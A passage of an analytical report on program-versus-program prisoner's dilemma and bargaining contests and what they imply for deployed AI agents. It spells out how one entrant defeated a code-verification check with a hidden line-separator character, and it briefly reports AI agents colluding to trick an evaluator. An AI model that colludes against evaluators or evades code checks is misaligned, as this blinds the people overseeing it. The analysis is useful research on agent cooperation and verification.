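The original runner-up, Champion, dropped to 12th. Knight and colleagues found that its code never reset a counter between matches, and they fixed the fault. They could not tell whether it had affected Axelrod's own results. Rerunning the program would not have exposed the fault, because every run repeats it.

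They then took 209 strategies that were not in the original tournament and tried adding every combination of one, two, three or four of them, nearly 79 million combinations in all. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many were added. But when they put all 272 strategies into one tournament, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat finished lower. Researchers had used machine learning to train 11 of the top 15.

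| | Original 63 entries | All 272 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the original entries | Tit-for-tat, 1st | Borufsen's, 16th |
| Average rate of cooperation | 75% | 63% |

When four new programs are added to 63 entries, 94% of the field is still original. The small additions therefore tested whether tit-for-tat could still do well with a few new programs among the original ones, and it could. In a 2025 blog post of the same title, Knight argues that the original field suited tit-for-tat unusually well, and that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

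Like those small additions, the bootstrap can't account for schemes that no entrant thought of. It only resamples the existing entries, for example by drawing Mirror three times or leaving it out. Tieman and Markou therefore describe their intervals as conditional on the models they evaluated.

The variance formula assumes that authors are independent draws from one population. Axelrod's entrants were not independent of each other. They knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and Knight and colleagues say that many designed their strategies to resemble it or to work well with it. The 2013 entrants had discussed mimics with each other for weeks, so their programs may count as fewer independent draws than there are programs.

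The comparison is limited because Axelrod's strategies played repeated games and saw only the history of moves, never the opponent's code. Most of the findings also concern rankings, and a strategy can fall in a ranking without cooperating any less. The fall in average cooperation from 75% to 63% is more relevant, but it covers every strategy, including those not meant to be cooperative. It doesn't measure how often conditional cooperators that read each other's code would fail to cooperate in a larger pool, but it does give a reason to doubt that 11 or 21 entrants are typical.

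### The analyst's choice

The remaining source of error is the decision about which programs count as conditional cooperators, and neither reruns nor extra authors reduce this error. In the invented pool of five programs, three defensible rules about intent gave mutual defection rates of 0%, 50% and 83%. A pool of 5,000 with the same mix of programs would give much the same spread, with a tiny standard error around each rate.

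The real counts are also sensitive to which programs are included. The 2014 rate depends on whether it includes the program that its author had tried to withdraw, and Glass's game has no failures without Cooperation coalition and Chivalry. But those were the only two texts that ever took from another conditional cooperator, so removing them after seeing the results guarantees a perfect record. The upper limit for five programs with no failures is 78%, and even that assumes that nobody chose the five by looking at the results.

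## How far do these results carry over to realistic agents?

Most of the programs in these contests were hobby projects. Deployed agents are those that people or companies put to work, for example to trade or negotiate with other people's agents. No study seems to have measured how often deployed agents fail to cooperate because their designs are incompatible. The next best approach is to consider whether each difference between contests and deployment would raise or lower the failure rate.

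| Difference in deployment | Likely effect on the failure rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owners care about their own results more than their rank | Slightly lower | A few clear cases in contests |
| Developers can agree on shared code | Much lower among those who keep to it | One contest, with a different game |
| Developers have more time and better tools | Lower for crashes, unclear for incompatible designs | Known causes of contest failures |
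| Developers can test against other people's agents | Lower, if they pick the right ones | Mostly indirect |
| Agents rarely see each other's exact code | Probably higher, though some causes of failure disappear | Simulations and the 2014 contest |

### Prizes for finishing first

An entrant who wants to finish first has a different aim from a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who only wants points. Before the 2013 contest, a reader gave an example in which four programs play each other, and each program in a pair gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

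| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B cooperate with each other | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Every pair cooperates except A and D | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A earns more points in the second case but ties for first place only in the first case. If A's author wants the prize, the extra cooperation leaves them worse off.

Some entrants acted on this incentive. Quinn's program slept for nine seconds to make its rivals lose a point, and TatForTit gave up 2 points to make a rival lose 7. The owner of a deployed agent usually has no such motive, although two companies competing for the same customers might. One commenter in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* proposed removing the motive from contests by rewarding every player according to performance with something unlimited, such as funny cat pictures.

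Paying everyone by the point would probably have improved cooperation only slightly. Selbram's program defected against always-cooperate programs to gain an extra point, and DavidMonRoBot defected in the last round to gain two. Both authors would have had the same reason to do this under that payment rule.

A prize can also lead people to make deals outside the game. In *This class teaches me to not trust my classmates* (2015), a lecturer describes a classroom prisoner's dilemma in which one team agreed to defect so that a coalition could share the prize. The lecturer estimates that this happens about half the time. A defection in a contest record may therefore be part of a cooperative arrangement that the scores don't show.

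Other entrants were not trying to win. One 2023 entry listed by Manifold was just `r = 2`, which was certain to be disqualified because only 0 and 1 were valid moves. Joke entries affect a contest's overall share of cooperative moves but hardly affect the mutual defection rate, except when they lead other authors to add rules that exploit weak opponents.

Deployed agents also have owners with reputations to protect, which may make cooperation more likely. A commenter on the 2013 results recalled low-stakes prisoner's dilemmas at workshops run by CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Everyone cooperated when they played openly, but someone defected the first time they played semi-anonymously. The commenter mentioned several other differences between the games, so this anecdote is only weak evidence about the effect of reputation.

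Higher stakes could have the opposite effect, because an owner who might lose real money has more reason to add strict checks. In 2013, selbram's strict check was one reason it didn't reach mutual cooperation with other cooperators.

### What happened when ten people agreed in advance

The failure rate is meant to describe authors who work independently. The best-documented case of authors who instead agreed on a program beforehand is a contest that the LessWrong user lsusr ran in October 2020. *The Darwin Game* (2020) contains the rules and many of the players' own accounts.

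On each turn, two programs each chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored anything. Two equal partners could do best by taking turns playing 3 and 2, for an average of 2.5 points each.

Every entrant started with 100 copies of their program in a shared pool. After each round of matches, a program's share of all the points became its share of the pool, so successful programs multiplied and others died out. Programs had access to their opponent's code and the round number. A program that played against its own copy automatically got 2.5 points per turn. The pool contained 54 programs, including many simple ones that lsusr had added.

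The contest was a Nash bargaining game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as one commenter pointed out and lsusr agreed. In a Nash bargaining game, two players get nothing if their demands add up to too much. The best reply to a 3 in this contest is a 2, so a player scores more by giving way to an aggressive opponent, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is always the best reply. The contest therefore can't be used to estimate a mutual defection rate, but it does show what an agreement can achieve and how it can break down.

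#### The shared program

The player Vanilla_cabs proposed that a group submit a common program, CloneBot, which would cooperate with other clones and become increasingly aggressive towards everyone else. From round 90, when the group expected to have eliminated its rivals, each clone would switch to private code written by its author, and the members would compete with each other. Vanilla_cabs included this final stage because a tie would be boring and members wanted a chance to win.

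A similar group had nearly won an earlier version of the game, but a member who cooperated with both sides had exploited the group. Vanilla_cabs wanted the programs to enforce the agreement this time. Each clone read its opponent's code and compared everything before the private section with its own. It also checked that every line of the private section was indented by at least eight spaces, which was meant to stop that code from taking effect early. A rule based on the two private sections decided which clone played 3 first, so the clones wasted no turns settling the order.

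Ten people joined, including Vanilla_cabs. Eight submitted the common program, one submitted nothing, and one, Multicore, submitted a different program disguised as a clone.

Like Multicore, philh and Taleuntum considered cheating. Vanilla_cabs had left an obvious hole in an early version to see who would report it. Of the three members who saw that version, only Lanrian did. Philh and Taleuntum kept quiet because they hoped to exploit a hole themselves. After Vanilla_cabs closed that hole, neither could find another, and both submitted real clones. At least three of the ten members therefore looked for a way around the agreement, and the code check stopped two of them.

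It took Multicore more than eight hours to beat the check. The method relied on an obscure character called the group separator:

1. The Python function that the check used to split code into lines treats this character as a line break. Python itself does not when it runs a program.
2. Multicore found a comment in the shared code and replaced every line break after it with the character.
3. The check still saw the same separate lines as in a real clone, so it accepted the program.
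4. Python saw one long comment and skipped it, then ran Multicore's own code underneath.

Philh had put the chance of a recognised clone breaking the rules at 5%, and later called that estimate embarrassing.

#### Who won

Multicore won. In the official run, all eight clones died out between rounds 43 and 49, long before the showdown. The last rival, a simple program by a player called Insub, lasted until round 1208.

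Multicore's program cooperated with the clones for as long as they survived, but it broke the agreement by also cooperating with outsiders. Players commenting on an unofficial run in *The Darwin Game* explained why this worked. The clones attacked outsiders by playing 3, and whenever an outsider also played 3, neither scored. The clones and outsiders therefore kept each other's scores down while Multicore's program earned points from both. Multicore had also persuaded two people to submit helper programs that gave Multicore's program extra points early on.

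Members of the group submitted nine programs, which form 36 pairs. Judging from the players' accounts, the programs in every pair recognised each other and cooperated, though this report had no match records to check that count against. Copy-matching, which almost guarantees failure when authors write their programs separately, seems to have worked perfectly for these authors, who shared a file. Yet eight of the nine programs lost to the ninth, so cooperation between every pair did not mean that the agreement served its members.

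The result also depended on the contest's software. In the unofficial run, which left out one program by mistake, the clones again died before round 90. But *The Mutant Game* describes a run with bugs in the contest code in which every outsider died, leaving only the clones and Multicore's disguised program, and a clone eventually won.

Deployed agents could use a shared standard in much the same way, and their developers would have contracts and reputations to support it. But agents that share code also share its bugs. A player who disapproved of the group asked its members how surprised they would be if a single bug disqualified all the clones.

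### Time, tools and testing

BloodyShrimp inferred from how badly most of the code was formatted that many of the 2013 entrants had little experience with Lisp. Another entrant skipped a test for random opponents because writing a loop in Lisp was too much bother. In 2023 King offered to translate plain-English strategies into JavaScript, or to teach people the basics in a 30-to-90-minute call. Even so, syntax errors eliminated eight of the 54 programs that started.

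Professional developers would catch nearly all of these mistakes. A language model can also catch many of them. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, programs that a model wrote separately failed to cooperate in at most 2 of 10 pairs.

Contest entrants could rarely test their programs against the ones they would meet. Deployed agents stay in use longer, so their developers can notice a failure and fix it. King's sequel on Manifold, with its published rounds, might have shown how much this helps, but he did not finish it.

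Testing can also mislead a developer who chooses the wrong opponents. After entries to the Darwin Game closed, Taleuntum simulated it up to round 160 with eight programs. Multicore's program and two clones, one of them Taleuntum's, survived with roughly equal shares. In the official run, both clones were eliminated by round 49. The trial had only four outsiders, two of them Multicore's helpers, while the official run had more than 40. Taleuntum noticed that Multicore's early lead in the trial faded once the outsiders had been eliminated.

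### Agents that see less of each other

In most of the contests, programs could read their opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this is rare in practice. One agent may be able to question another without seeing how it works, or may know only which company made it.

In the simulations with imperfect signals, more information about the opponent led to more cooperation. If the signal is the same for every opponent, a program cannot adjust to the one it faces, and the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which both defect. Cooperation should therefore fail more often when programs have less information about each other.

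A small change in the share of conditional cooperators can determine whether they cooperate with each other. Suppose that each one requires 80% confidence that its opponent is also a conditional cooperator, and knows only which company made the opponent. If 75% of each company's agents are conditional cooperators, none of them reaches 80% confidence, and every pair of them ends in mutual defection. If the share rises to 80%, every pair cooperates, even though the agents are no more compatible than before.

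Agents that can't see each other's code can't reject each other over how it is written. In 2014, when programs could simulate their opponents but not read them, most pairs of conditional cooperators cooperated. Glass argues that what one agent knows about another normally comes from an investigation, summed up in a description. Rewriting the code without changing what it does leaves the description much the same, so small differences in how the code is written matter less. But the reader may misjudge the description, and agents may then defect against cooperators by mistake.

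With real agents, a company's description of its agent could also be false or out of date. This can't happen in Glass's game, because the judge applies each player's text as that player's strategy. Multicore's disguise shows that even a careful check of the full code can be wrong.

Simulating an opponent is also risky because it means running a stranger's code. In the Darwin Game, a program called AbstractSpyTreeBot simulated MeasureBot, whose code altered AbstractSpyTreeBot so that it always played 0. MeasureBot then played 5. Multicore feared this kind of attack, so Multicore's program simulated only programs with at most two opening brackets. In *The Darwin Game* (2020), Multicore reports that the rule was so strict that the program simulated only its own two helpers. Running the opponent's code in a sandbox would reduce the danger, but companies may still refuse to share their code. If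 they refuse, mimics would be hard to deploy, even though they are among the more compatible designs in theory.

Agents may sometimes cooperate without any of this. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, although this seemed to be against their individual interests. Such cases suggest that contests could overstate how often real agents fail to cooperate. They are weak evidence about independent authors, though, because agents with similar training may be closer to copies of one program. (Here the cooperation was itself the problem, since the agents were colluding against the people evaluating them.)

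### Would serious design remove the failures?

An optimist would say that the contests mostly measured amateur programming. A third of the 2023 submissions never competed. In the wider 2013 count, the crash in nshepperd's program affected 4 of the 10 pairs, and a single trial match might have exposed it. Theoretical designs also exist that cooperate with each other even if different people write them in different languages, so a professional who read the literature would start well ahead of most entrants.

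Tools for checking compatibility are improving too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that writes computer-checked proofs that pairs of programs will cooperate. Two developers could use something similar before releasing their agents, but they would have to share their programs, and a proof can't make an incompatible pair compatible. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to formally verify an arbitrary program whose author may be hostile.

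The optimistic argument also assumes that better programmers would use their skill to cooperate, but two very well-engineered programs don't support this. Multicore wrote the most successful program in the Darwin Game, and it broke an agreement among cooperators. A user of the same name won in 2023 with a program that cooperated with tit-for-tat but exploited programs that always cooperated or forgave too easily.

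A pessimist would reply that many failures involved no mistake a programmer could fix. SimpleTFTseer and DavidMonRoBot both did what their authors intended. So did the two texts in Glass's game that took from each other because they differed on how to treat a generous third party. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in one pair of programs, one defects while the other cooperates, so more debugging would not help that pair.

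A pessimist might argue that professional agents will be more elaborate, with more special rules that could prevent cooperation. Suppose each special rule in a program has a 2% chance of preventing cooperation with a random opponent, independently of the other rules. If both programs have 5 such rules, 18% of pairs would fail to cooperate (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). With 20 rules each, 55% would fail.

That calculation assumes that a new rule can only do harm, but a rule can also repair a clash, for instance by letting a program recognise another scheme and adapt to it. In the earlier example with three schemes, making the smallest group flexible cut the failure rate from 62% to 30%. Some of the 2014 programs were fairly elaborate, and most of them cooperated with each other.

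The Darwin Game results on complexity are also unclear. Multicore's winning program had more than 250 lines, but Insub came second with a rule that fits in a few sentences. A program with 528 lines died in round 109, while one that just alternated between 2 and 3 survived until round 90 and outlived all the clones. These results measure success in a bargaining game rather than compatibility, but they don't suggest that elaborate programs always clash more.

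Crashes and syntax errors will probably become rarer as programs improve, but conflicts between programs that each work on their own will probably persist. There is little evidence that these conflicts become more common as programs improve. However, a company that tests its agents only against each other would probably miss them.
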